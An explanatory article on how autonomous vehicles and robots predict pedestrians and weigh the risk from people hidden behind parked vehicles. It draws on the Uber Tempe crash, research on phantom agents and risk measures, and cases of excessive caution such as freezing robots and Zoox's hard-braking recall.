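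The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | unknown | stays still |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | continues along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between staying still and continuing along that lane |
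| 2.6 s | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | continues along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 s | unknown | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | fully in the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right around the woman. That would have worked if she had stood still, but she was walking from left to right. By 1.2 seconds, the car could no longer steer around her, and the software detected an emergency. A built-in delay then held back the brakes for one second. At 0.2 seconds, the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown, because its designers had not allowed it to brake hard only to soften a collision. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

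Perception, prediction and emergency braking all failed. The perception software never classified her consistently, and never as a pedestrian. The prediction software forecast that she would stand still or turn along a lane, even though the system had measured her moving steadily across the road. It made this error because it was designed to discard past positions and did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a person's possible goals. It could forecast such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if the person had been consistently classified as a pedestrian. The emergency rules then delayed and weakened the braking.

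A much simpler forecast would have done better. The pedestrian entered the lane next to the car's about 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's lane 2.4 seconds later. If the lane was 3.7 m wide, she was walking at about 1.5 m/s. While the car still had ample room to stop, extending that movement in a straight line would have predicted that she would end up in front of it.

The braking delay mattered less than this lost time. If the software had begun braking at 1.2 seconds, within Uber's limit on how quickly deceleration could build up, the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted afterwards, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

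Along with the change to movement histories, Uber's engineers later removed the delay and added crossing away from a crosswalk to the goals a pedestrian could have. In their simulation of the crash, the new software identified her as a pedestrian 88 m away, forecast that she would cross, and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation can't show how much the new forecasts contributed to the earlier braking, because the new software also classified her correctly.

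The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions. Such a crossing was unlikely on any one trip, but Uber could be nearly certain that its cars would meet some over 50,000 trips.

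### Widening the forecast when it fails

Uber's software kept forecasting paths that the woman was visibly not taking. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a robot measure how well its forecasts are working and become less certain when they fail.

Their model assumes that a person usually moves towards a goal by a direct route. If she is at position x, the probability that she makes movement u is

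P(u | x; β) = e^(βQ(x,u)) / Σ e^(βQ(x,u′))

Q is higher for movements that lead more directly to the goal, and the sum covers every movement u′ she could make. All movements are equally likely if β is 0, and she almost always takes the most direct one if β is large. Researchers often call β a measure of the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model. Someone who walks around a puddle that the robot hasn't detected is behaving sensibly, and the prediction is wrong because the model leaves out the puddle.

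The robot keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten possible values of β. After each observed movement, it applies Bayes' rule:

b_new(β) = P(u | x; β) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′) b(β′)

Suppose that there are only two values and five directions in which a woman could move. With high confidence, the model gives 90% to walking straight on and 1% to a sharp left turn. With low confidence, it gives each direction 20%. She has been walking straight, so the robot puts 95% on high confidence. Then she turns sharply left. The new probability of high confidence is

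0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20) = 49%

A second movement to which the high-confidence model assigns an equally low probability cuts that model's own probability to 5%. The robot forecasts her next step by averaging the two models, weighted by their probabilities. The forecast chance that she will move in the direction the high-confidence model rated at 1% rises from 2% before she turned to 19% after the second surprise. The planner rejects any point on the robot's path where the chance of a collision is above 1%, so the robot now keeps further away. Between observations, the software also moves the two models' probabilities back towards equality, so that old evidence counts for less.

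Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone that had to fly across the same room. They compared their method with two others, one that kept the drone's confidence high and one that kept it low.

- When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew, all three drones performed about equally well.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance. The other two came closer to the person and also took longer to arrive.
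- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

The coffee spill result is the most useful, because always keeping confidence in the predictions low was neither safer nor faster than adjusting it to the evidence. But the test used a slow drone and one walking adult at a time, and the model assumed that people don't react to the drone. The planner's 1% limit also applies only to the risk at the most dangerous moment of the flight, so the risk over the whole flight can be higher.

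The software has a more basic weakness when a car passes a child. Each predictable step she takes along the pavement raises the software's confidence and narrows its forecast, which lets the car plan to pass her faster or closer. That confidence falls only after she has begun to run. At ten observations a second, two surprising observations take 0.2 seconds, and a car at 25 mph covers 2.2 m in that time. This works well when someone changes course 30 m ahead, but it doesn't slow the car in advance for someone who could change course 7 m ahead.

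### Later versions

The original method was slow to compute, which limited the robot's speed and the number of people it could track. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), Lu, Bui and colleagues ran the same kind of update on a graphics processor. This produced about 125 forecasts a second for one person, about 300 times as many as a simple version on an ordinary processor. Their robot then moved among up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 m room.

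At first the system was too cautious, because the combined forecasts filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues solved this by assuming that a person who is standing still will not move off at high speed. This assumption is reasonable for adults in a grocery store, but on a street it would rule out a child who stands at the kerb and then sprints. Lu and colleagues still observed near misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and differences between the model and real behaviour.

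Other researchers leave the predictor alone and adjust a safety margin around its forecast. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, draw an ellipse around each forecast position and change its size q after every observation:

q_new = q + γ(m − α)

Here m is 1 if the person was outside the ellipse and 0 if she was inside, γ sets how fast the size changes, and α is the acceptable share of misses. With α at 10%, a miss enlarges the ellipse by nine times as much as a success shrinks it, so the size settles at a level where about one forecast in ten misses.

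The researchers tested a simulated robot among 20 people. In crowds like those it had trained on, it collided with someone in 2.2% of runs. The rate rose to 13.3% when people merged into a narrow stream, 21.4% when they crossed its route in a fast flow, and 24.3% when most of them sped up during the run. In the crossing flow, people walked at about 1.8 m/s, compared with about 1 m/s in training. The ellipses for the next time step contained the person 81% of the time, short of the 90% target, partly because the researchers had capped the ellipses' size. The method did better than its closest predecessor, which collided in 26.8% of the crossing runs.

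*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar margin but checks each plan against it before the robot moves. If the plan fails, the software checks alternatives such as slowing down, holding still or braking while turning. If those all fail too, the robot brakes and records that it had no action it could certify as safe. Recording this is better than assuming that braking is always safe, because someone may be about to walk into the robot from behind.

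Guo and colleagues also prove a long-run limit on the share of time steps in which the robot gets too close to people. The limit is the chosen miss rate plus the share of time steps in which the robot failed to track someone or had no certified action. Because this limits only the average, the failures can still happen close together. With a miss rate of 1%, a robot could spend 36 seconds in an hour too close to people, all during its one encounter with a running child.

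It would help to know in advance when a predictor is in unfamiliar conditions. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, train an extra network to forecast the second half of a track from the first half. Since the second half has already happened, the software can check that forecast immediately. If the extra network needs an unusually large correction, this suggests that the main predictor may also be unreliable. In tests on two sets of driving recordings, this method detected unfamiliar conditions substantially better than earlier ones. But it would give no warning before a child runs if her track until then was ordinary.

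### The toddler who fell in Noe Valley

In the near miss in San Francisco's Noe Valley, a two-year-old in plain view abruptly stopped doing the most likely thing. She fell in the crosswalk just as the Waymo car was pulling away from a stop sign, and her father put her stroller between her and the car. Maxwell, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that the father said the car was displaying a signal that it would yield, but he didn't wait to see whether it would.

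He believes he prevented a collision, while Waymo says the car had already stopped. The accounts differ mainly in the order of two events that may have been less than a second apart. The car's final distance of about 13 feet doesn't show which account is right, because the car could have stopped there for the child or for the stroller. The car's log should show when the brakes came on.

If the planner had expected the girl to keep walking, the car would have set off before she was clear. Suppose she had 2 m left to walk at 0.8 m/s, and the car started from rest 8 m from the crosswalk and accelerated at 1 m/s². She would have been out of its path after 2.5 seconds and the car would have reached the crosswalk after 4, so under that forecast it would not have needed to wait for her to finish crossing.

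If she fell one second after the car set off, the forecast was wrong, but the car was still 7.5 m away, moving at only 1 m/s, and could have stopped within about 0.3 m. If the software had kept to its forecast, as Uber's did in Tempe, the car would have reached her three seconds later at 9 mph. The early start was therefore safe only if the software detected the fall and abandoned its plan. Confidence-aware prediction would suit this case well because it would need only two or three surprising observations, which the car had time to collect.

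The same forecast would also have failed to predict what the father did. He was crossing with his daughter, then ran towards the car because it was moving. A model that assumes people don't react to the machine can't predict this, and Lu and colleagues found that people often changed their behaviour in response to the robot. Under the assumptions above, if the girl had kept walking, waiting for her to clear the car's path would have delayed it by at most 2.5 seconds. When she fell, a waiting car would have been standing still, and her father would have had much less reason to put himself in front of it.

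## Risk: weighing rare harm against delay

The car in Noe Valley had a child in view and could respond when she fell. A car passing a row of parked vehicles may have nobody in view, so its planner has to infer from clues whether someone might be there. Slowing down at every gap delays the passengers by a few seconds each time, and nearly always nobody steps out, but a car that never slows down will eventually injure somebody. To weigh the delay against the risk of injury, the planner has to estimate how likely a person is to step out and how badly the car would hurt them.

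### Clues in the visible street

Besides the density of parked cars, the number of pedestrians in view and the distance to a crosswalk, Koç and colleagues use the distances to the nearest parked car and the nearest visible pedestrian. The software multiplies each of these by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score s, and converts the score to a probability:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

A score of −5 gives a probability of 0.7% and a score of −4 gives 1.8%, so a small change in the weights can more than double a low probability. Koç and colleagues chose the weights by hand and acknowledge that better ones may exist. These probabilities can show that one street is more dangerous than another, but they are not measured frequencies.

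The car responds at lower probabilities when the hidden spot is close. It is most cautious about spots so near that it couldn't stop in time even with its hardest braking, and somewhat less cautious about spots where it could stop in time only by braking uncomfortably hard. Depending on the result, it drives at the speed limit or at one of two lower speeds.

The researchers simulated 1,000 drives in each of three settings, on a 96-metre road with a speed limit of 30 km/h (19 mph). The table shows how many drives each controller completed.

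| Controller | One or two parked cars | Several parked cars | Every space full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koç and colleagues | 996 | 986 | 988 |
| Always 20 km/h | 992 | 916 | 956 |
| 30 km/h, but 10 km/h near a crosswalk | 966 | 856 | 870 |
| Always 30 km/h | 898 | 652 | 664 |

The new controller did best in every setting, but simply driving at 20 km/h was almost as good when few cars were parked. The simulated streets were unusually busy. With several parked cars, the new controller recorded about 11 attempts to yield per drive, or one every 9 metres. Slowing down for hidden people is often useful on a street that busy, but on an ordinary street it would mostly make the drive longer. Koç and colleagues did not report journey times.

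### Phantom agents

Many planners place a phantom agent, an imagined road user, in an occluded area and predict its movements as if it were real. Andersson and Hellring (2025), in *Risk assessment for autonomous vehicles in occluded areas*, recommend using a map to put phantoms only where people are likely to be. For example, a phantom car should be on the correct side of the road. They accept that a real car could be on the wrong side, but argue that implausible phantoms make a vehicle drive so conservatively that its behaviour surprises others and can cause accidents. As a result, a cyclist riding against the traffic may have no corresponding phantom.

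Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2018), in *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, fill hidden stretches of road with phantom vehicles, about 33,000 for every 100 metres. Each has a random position and a random speed of up to 12 m/s. The software moves them forward by 1.5 seconds and adds up the danger from those that end up near the car's path. The planner then picks the acceleration with the lowest total of danger and lost speed. In simulated left turns across traffic, its collision rate was about a fifth of the rate for a planner that ignored hidden vehicles.

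Yu and colleagues "assume no prior knowledge", so they make every position and speed equally likely for their phantoms. This assumes that an alley at midnight is as busy as a main road at rush hour. *DRIFT* (2026) models risk as spreading across a map like a fluid. To avoid "arbitrary priors", it starts with zero risk everywhere, which assumes that nobody was there before the car arrived, and then lets risk build up in areas that stay hidden.

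Measuring how often people come out would be better, but it takes a great deal of driving. If a fleet passes 3,000 similar gaps and nobody comes out, its operator can be 95% confident only that the chance of someone coming out is below 1 in 1,000 per gap. That chance differs between a school at drop-off time and the same spot on a Sunday, so the operator would need thousands of passes for each kind of place and time.

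### Deciding under a belief

Besides choosing a speed, a planner can make the car edge forward to get a better view. Researchers often model this choice as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the car must act without knowing everything that matters. The parts of a POMDP for a child who may be behind a parked van are as follows.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| State | The car's position and speed, and whether a child is behind the van |
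| Observation | What the sensors detect, such as an empty patch of pavement |
| Belief | The probability of each possible state, such as 2% that a child is there |
| Action | Accelerate, keep the same speed or brake |
| Cost | Penalties for a collision, for delay and for harsh braking |

After each action a and observation o, the software updates its belief b:

b_new(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

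T is the probability that state s turns into state s′ after the action, O is the probability of the observation in the new state, and the sum covers every earlier state. The software then scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the planner estimates a 2% probability that a child is behind the van. The car rolls forward until its sensors cover half of the hidden space, and they detect no one there. The chance of this result would be 50% if a child were standing still behind the van, and 100% if no child were there. The updated probability is 0.02 × 0.5 / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 1), or about 1%. The planner searches for the actions with the lowest expected total penalty, including penalties after such updates, so a slow approach can be worthwhile because it allows faster driving later.

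Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, applied this model to a simulated road on the Stanford campus, where a large stationary vehicle hides a crosswalk. The state is the car's speed, its distance along the road and whether a pedestrian is crossing. At each step the car observes how much of the scene is hidden and whether it has detected a pedestrian, then chooses a fraction of its normal speed, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. It earns 100 points for reaching the end of the road, but loses 50 for moving while somebody is crossing and 5 for exceeding 6 m/s when it can't see a pedestrian crossing. The initial belief is uniform, which means a 50% chance that somebody is on the crosswalk.

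When the vehicle ahead hid a pedestrian, Thornton's car slowed to about 2 m/s and crept up behind the vehicle until it was too close to steer around it. Thornton judged this too conservative. With a simpler controller, which slowed the car in proportion to how much was hidden, the car got past but then sped up and narrowly missed the pedestrian.

One likely reason for the overcaution is the 50% starting belief, which would be far too high for most crosswalks. Another is Thornton's solution method, which assumes that the car will know the full state after its next step. Under that assumption, the car gains nothing by edging forward for a better view.

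### Phantom pedestrians for a shuttle bus

A shuttle bus has to pull away from stops where passengers have just got off and may be about to walk out in front of it. Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Occlusion Scenario Coverage with a POMDP-based Behavior Planner*, place phantom pedestrians at the edge of the bus's view near crosswalks and bus stops. At each step of the plan, the chance that a phantom steps out is

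P = K(D − d)/D + u/L

up to a maximum of 1. K is the chance at the risky place itself, such as a crosswalk. It shrinks with the distance d from that place and reaches zero at D. The second term covers newly visible space. If the bus's view grows by u metres, and the designer expects one person in every L metres, the chance of finding someone is u/L.

The researchers did not publish the values of K, D and L or any measurements behind them. The formula also gives a chance per time step, but the time steps lengthen from half a second at the start of the plan to two seconds at the end. For example, if K is 30%, D is 20 m, and the phantom is 5 m from a crosswalk, the first term is 22.5%. If the phantom stays at that distance, the chance that it steps out is 64% over the first two seconds, which contain four time steps, but only 22.5% over a single two-second time step later in the plan.

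The planner looks ten seconds ahead and chooses whether to accelerate or brake at 1.5 m/s² or keep the same speed. It assigns a penalty of 100,000 points for hitting a real road user and 10,000 for hitting a phantom. It also adds 200 points at each step for every 1 m/s below the desired speed, and a further penalty for accelerating or braking.

The lower penalty for phantoms is hard to justify. The appearance probability already allows for the chance that nobody is there, so lowering the penalty counts the same doubt twice. Driving 5 m/s below the desired speed for the first two seconds adds about 4,000 penalty points. At 10,000 points per phantom, slowing down is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a collision by 40 percentage points, whereas four would be enough with the penalty for a real person.

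Zhang and colleagues compared the new planner with a version that always planned for a phantom to come out and one that was given everyone's position. At a crosswalk with two pedestrians behind a parked car, the new planner approached slowly, stopped, and waited until both had left the road, because they could have been blocking its view of others. At a bus stop, it let a passenger cross in front and then pulled away slowly. The version that always planned for a phantom got stuck in both places. These were individual simulated runs, so they don't show how often the bus would hit someone.

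The software finds its plan by sampling possible futures, and Nyberg and colleagues note that such planners struggle with rare events. If a child runs out in one in 1,000 futures and the software samples 500, there is a 61% chance that no sample includes the child. The planner would then choose a speed as if she could not appear.

### Counting how badly someone would be hurt

Zhang and colleagues assign the same 100,000-point penalty to a collision at 2 mph as to one at 20 mph. With a flat penalty, braking doesn't improve the planner's score once a collision is certain. It would still reduce the harm, because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, and a pedestrian's risk of serious injury rises steeply over the range of speeds in city traffic.

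The blind-spot module that Moller and colleagues published in 2024 at the Technical University of Munich does include severity. It places phantom agents in the occlusions. Phantom pedestrians walk straight across the road, while phantom cyclists and vehicles follow their lanes. For each path the car could take, the module calculates

R = max(p × H)

Here p is the probability of colliding with a phantom, and H is the probability that the collision would cause a serious injury, given its speed and angle. The maximum is over the possible collisions. The designer can set an upper limit on R, p or H, and on how hard the car would have to brake. The planner ranks the paths by its usual criteria, such as comfort and speed, and then rejects any that exceeds a limit.

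Moller and colleagues tested the module in simulated scenarios with a cyclist hidden behind a car at a left turn, a cyclist hidden by an oncoming truck, a pedestrian hidden around a right turn, and a row of parked cars. The table shows the results for the parked cars.

| Limit | Lowest speed | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 mph | yes |
| Needs at most 30% of full braking | 6.8 mph | yes |
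| Needs at most 20% of full braking | 3.5 mph | no |
| At most a 20% chance of serious injury | 8.4 mph | yes |
| At most a 10% chance of serious injury | 1.7 mph | no |

Both stricter limits prevented the collision, but only by slowing the car to walking pace or less. At the left turn, a car limited to 10% of full braking avoided the cyclist and never went below 6.8 mph. A car limited to 20% slowed to 5.0 mph but still hit the cyclist, probably because it started braking later.

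The probability p depends on whether the car and the phantom would meet, and Moller and colleagues don't describe any estimate of how likely it is that a real person is there. The car therefore slows as much for an unlikely phantom as for a likely one on the same path. Taking the maximum also means that the car slows no more for 12 gaps between parked cars outside a school than it would for the riskiest gap alone.

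The same group's next version, *From Shadows to Safety* (Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz, 2025), addresses some of this by using a range of phantoms with different behaviour and tracking hidden areas over time. In *Foresee the Unseen*, applying this kind of tracking to reachable sets let simulated cars cross intersections considerably faster with no loss of safety. Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz report a good balance between safety and traffic flow in their simulations, but say their method needs tests on real roads.

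Scoring severity can also favour slower driving. In *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026), a rival planner got a better risk score than the researchers' own planner. They suggest this was because the rival drove more slowly, and their score heavily penalises speed in risky areas.

### Four rules and three speeds

Even with a probability and a measure of harm, the planner needs a rule for deciding whether a danger is acceptable. Suppose a car passes a parked van at 25 mph, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a child runs out 7 m ahead. If the car starts braking after 0.2 seconds and slows at 7 m/s², it would hit her at 17 mph. We can assign that collision a loss of 1,000, and a loss of zero if she doesn't appear.

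- The expected loss is the average over all outcomes, 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.
- A chance constraint limits the probability of harm. If the limit is 1%, a danger with a probability of 0.1% passes, however large the loss.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst given fraction of outcomes. In the worst 1%, a tenth of the outcomes cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, so the CVaR is 100.
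- The worst case is 1,000.

At 20 mph, the car would hit the child at 6 mph. If the loss is proportional to the square of the impact speed, it falls to 120. At 15 mph, the car stops in time, so the loss is zero. In the table, the planner picks the fastest of the three speeds that keeps the chance of a collision below 1% or, under the other rules, the loss below 50.

| Rule | 25 mph | 20 mph | 15 mph | Chosen speed |
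|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 0.12 | 0 | 25 mph |
| Chance of a collision | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 25 mph |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 100 | 12 | 0 | 20 mph |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 120 | 0 | 15 mph |

The chance constraint ignores severity, so it would allow 40 mph as well as 25. A limit of 0.05% would force the car to slow to 15 mph, but it would still treat a collision at 6 mph the same as one at 17.

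CVaR takes severity into account without letting the single worst outcome decide everything. But if the chance of harm is below 1% and every other outcome has zero loss, the CVaR over the worst 1% is exactly 100 times the expected loss. Using it then amounts to counting harm 100 times as heavily, and the result is only as accurate as the estimated probability. If the real chance of a child running out were 1 in 100, the CVaR at 25 mph would be 1,000.

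*Robust Motion Planning in the Presence of Estimation Uncertainty* (2021) defines CVaR as the average of the losses above a threshold, called the value at risk. This works for losses that vary smoothly, but not in this example, where the threshold is zero and the only loss above it is 1,000. The formula would give 1,000 instead of 100.

Using expected loss looks reckless here mainly because the limit of 50 is so loose. Instead of applying a limit, a planner can add a penalty for delay to the expected loss and choose the option with the lowest total. Slowing from 25 to 20 mph along a 100-metre row of parked cars adds 2.2 seconds and removes an expected loss of 0.88. This planner would stay at 25 mph only if its designer considered hitting a child at 17 mph less bad than about 42 minutes of delay. If the chance of the child running out were only one in a million, the designer would have to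 consider the collision less bad than about 700 hours of delay. An expected-loss planner can therefore be very cautious, provided that the designer gives injury a realistic weight and doesn't underestimate the probability.

### Axioms for measuring risk

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that a robot's measure of risk should satisfy certain axioms. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the six:

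- Monotonicity: if one plan never costs more than another, whatever happens, it is not riskier.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss to a plan adds the same amount to its risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Convexity: the risk of a weighted average of two losses is no greater than the same average of their separate risks.
- Comonotonic additivity: if two losses always rise and fall together, their combined risk is the sum of the two.
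- Law invariance: two plans with the same probabilities of the same losses are equally risky.

Expected loss, CVaR and the worst case satisfy all six. Together, positive homogeneity and convexity imply that the risk of two dangers combined is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk and the closely related chance constraint break this rule. Suppose a street has two gaps, and the chance that a child runs out is 0.6% at each, independently of the other. Under a limit of 1%, each gap has a value at risk of zero and passes. But the chance that a child runs out of at least one is 1.2%, so the pair has a value at risk of 1,000 and fails. A planner that checks one gap at a time would approve a street with 100 such gaps, where the chance that a child runs out of at least one is 45%.

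Some engineers score a plan by its average loss plus the variance of that loss. This can break monotonicity, because one plan can score worse than another even though it never loses more. A plan that always loses 10 scores 10. A plan that loses either 10 or nothing, with equal probability, has an average loss of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 30.

*Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) argues that measures satisfying the first four axioms assess risk only at a single moment, so they fall short when conditions change over time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a school is letting out around the next corner. If it is, there is a 1% chance that a child will run out, and otherwise nobody will. Before the turn, the overall probability of a child running out is 0.1% and the CVaR is 100. Once the car has turned and detected the crowd, the probability is 1% and the CVaR is 1,000. With a limit of 500,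 the planner would approve the turn and then reject it halfway through, even though it had already allowed for a crowd. Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge that sequences of decisions require further properties.

### Who gains the time and who carries the danger

Most of these planners add danger and delay together, but different people bear them. A faster approach saves the passengers seconds, while the child behind the van bears most of the risk and gains nothing. If the designer counted every passenger's time, the planner would favor a higher speed past the same child for a shuttle bus carrying 20 people than for a car carrying one.

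Weighing harm and delay in a single sum has some merit. Bystanders are often passengers at other times, and if automated vehicles are too slow, people may go back to driving themselves, which could put the same bystanders in more danger. Caution can also hurt passengers, since those standing in a bus can fall when it brakes hard. The planner by Zhang and colleagues is gentle on them, never braking harder than 1.5 m/s². But a bus braking at that rate from 20 mph needs 27 m to stop. Unless a separate emergency system takes over, the bus has to slow down well in advance or leave people outside at risk.

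The child has no say in any of this, and it doesn't help her that the mistake was hers. Koç and colleagues criticise planners that consider only the collisions the car itself would cause, because failing to compensate for other people's errors can be morally wrong. Law invariance ensures that a given injury counts the same for a passenger and a bystander, but it doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't account for who benefits from the risk.

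A fairer design would limit the risk to bystanders first and save time only within that limit. The Munich module has much the same effect. The planner ranks the paths by comfort and speed first but then rejects any that exceed the harm limit, so a quicker trip can't make up for too much harm. The limit would still have to account for traffic. If each passing car has a one in a million chance of seriously injuring somebody, a planner that checks only its own car's risk would approve every trip, but with 1,000 cars passing each day, the street can expect a serious injury about every three years.

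## Excessive caution and its costs

A planner that protects bystanders is too cautious when its caution causes more harm than it prevents. That harm can include delays for passengers and other traffic, injuries from sudden braking, and streets blocked by a stationary car. Caution isn't excessive just because it annoys people. If a shuttle bus takes five seconds longer to pass a school at drop-off time, its passengers lose a little time, but a child who runs out is much less likely to be hurt.

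Whether a car was too cautious depends on the danger at the time it slowed down. Slowing beside a parked van can be reasonable even though, nearly every time, nobody comes out.

### Walking pace past parked campers

The earlier limits for passing parked vehicles applied to a car moving at a steady speed. Graubohm and colleagues also simulated a car that recalculates its limit continuously as it approaches. If a hidden person could enter the car's path at a point Δs ahead, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is

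v_max = √(t²a² + 2aΔs) − ta

This is the stopping-distance formula solved for speed, with delay t and deceleration a. The limit applies only while the person could reach that point before the car does. It stops applying shortly before the car gets there, because by then sensors at the car's front corners can detect anyone close behind the parked vehicle.

The researchers chose moderate values for walking speed (1.6 m/s), delay (one second) and deceleration (6.5 m/s²). These limit the car to 24 mph when the crossing point is 20 m ahead, 15 mph at 10 m, 9 mph at 5 m and 2 mph at 1 m. In their first example, a car on a road with a speed limit of 50 km/h (31 mph) passed a large camper van with a gap of 1 m. The car had to start slowing about 20 m before the van, and its permitted speed briefly fell below 1 m/s, slower than walking pace.

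They then simulated a narrow street with a 30 km/h speed limit, where oncoming traffic forced the car to pass three campers with a gap of 0.325 m. The extreme assumptions in the table include black ice and sprinting pedestrians.

| | No allowance for hidden people | Moderate assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest speed limit | none | 1.0 mph | 0.01 mph |
| Average speed past the campers | 18.6 mph | 6.4 mph | 1.2 mph |
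| Time for the whole stretch | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

Even under the moderate assumptions, the car braked uncomfortably and almost stopped at each camper. These assumptions still left out running children, icy roads and people climbing out of the parked vehicles.

Much of this slowness comes from the one-second delay, which the researchers chose partly because a car never reaches a new target speed instantly. A pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s covers the 1 m gap in 0.63 seconds, before the car has begun to brake, so no steady speed is safe. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the earlier formula would let the car pass the single camper at a steady 12 mph. Campers are also a harder case than ordinary parked cars, because a sensor on the car's roof can often see over an ordinary car's bonnet.

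Driving slowly past the three campers adds 12.3 seconds. Whether that is excessive depends on how often people step out. Suppose a car that didn't slow down would hit somebody once in a million passes. With one passenger per car, preventing one collision would take a total of 142 days of passengers' time, which many people would accept to spare a child a serious injury. If the collision happened once in a billion passes, preventing it would take about 390 years, or roughly five human lifetimes. Delays to people in cars stuck behind would add to the total.

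Graubohm and colleagues argue that the public, not developers alone, should decide which of these collisions to accept. A city could also avoid much of the dilemma by removing roadside objects that can hide people, for example by moving parking elsewhere.

### Robots that stop and cannot restart

A crowd can stop a robot completely even when everybody is in view. Suppose ten people stand in a hall 10 m square and each can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction. After two seconds, each person's reachable set is a disc with a radius of 3 m. The ten discs have a combined area of 283 m², nearly three times the floor's, so the robot is unlikely to find a path that avoids them all. In 2010 the roboticists Trautman and Krause called this the "freezing robot problem".

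According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot can freeze even if it predicts everyone's path exactly, unless its software also models cooperation. A dense crowd may have no gap wide enough for the robot until somebody makes room. People routinely make room for one another, so Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict the robot's path and everyone else's jointly, giving low probability to combinations of paths that lead to collisions.

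A robot and a woman approaching each other in a corridor show the difference. Each can take the north side or the south side. If the robot treats her choice as an independent coin toss, it calculates a 50% chance of a collision on either side and stops. A joint model might make combinations in which both take the same side 100 times less likely. If the robot takes the north side, the probability that she does too is then

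0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5) = 1%

The robot can now move, but only because it predicts that she will make way. If she is reading her phone, the real chance of a collision is still 50%. If one person in 20 is that distracted, the average chance is 3.4%, more than three times the robot's estimate. Even a toddler who has seen the robot may not make way.

*Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) replaces such hand-picked factors with a model learned from recordings of how people move around one another, but the robot still has to assume that the person in front of it will behave like the people in the recordings. *Frozone* (2020) instead steers the robot away from areas where it would be likely to freeze and get in people's way. This reduces freezing, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't eliminate it without human cooperation. A contingency plan also helps,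 because the robot can start to pass slowly and stop if the woman doesn't move over.

A vehicle can be stuck even longer beside something that blocks its view than in front of a crowd, because a crowd eventually moves on but a parked van may stay all day. Waiting beside the van also reveals very little about who is behind it. Zhang and colleagues explain that always planning for a hidden road user to emerge at top speed can leave a shuttle bus unable to move at all. They recommend advancing carefully to get a better view.

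Stationary robotaxis have caused problems on public roads, though the evidence of injury is limited. NHTSA (2024) reviewed incidents in which Cruise cars became immobilised and found none that led to a crash or injury. It noted that the danger depends heavily on where the car stops and whether its hazard lights are on. However, a CNN investigation found that Waymo cars had disrupted emergency responses, as summarised in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). If a car waits for a pedestrian who isn't there and delays an ambulance by a few minutes, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit of waiting.

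### Hard braking and the traffic behind

A car that brakes hard for a false alarm can injure the people behind it. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating Zoox after two motorcyclists rear-ended its test cars, which had braked suddenly. By the time it closed the case, NHTSA (2025) had found that Zoox's software contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a term that includes motorcyclists. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles, stating that the software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard".

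According to NHTSA's recall notice (2025), the cars could brake this way when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind. The braking was at least meant to protect the cyclist, but braking in front of a fast-approaching motorcyclist makes a collision more likely.

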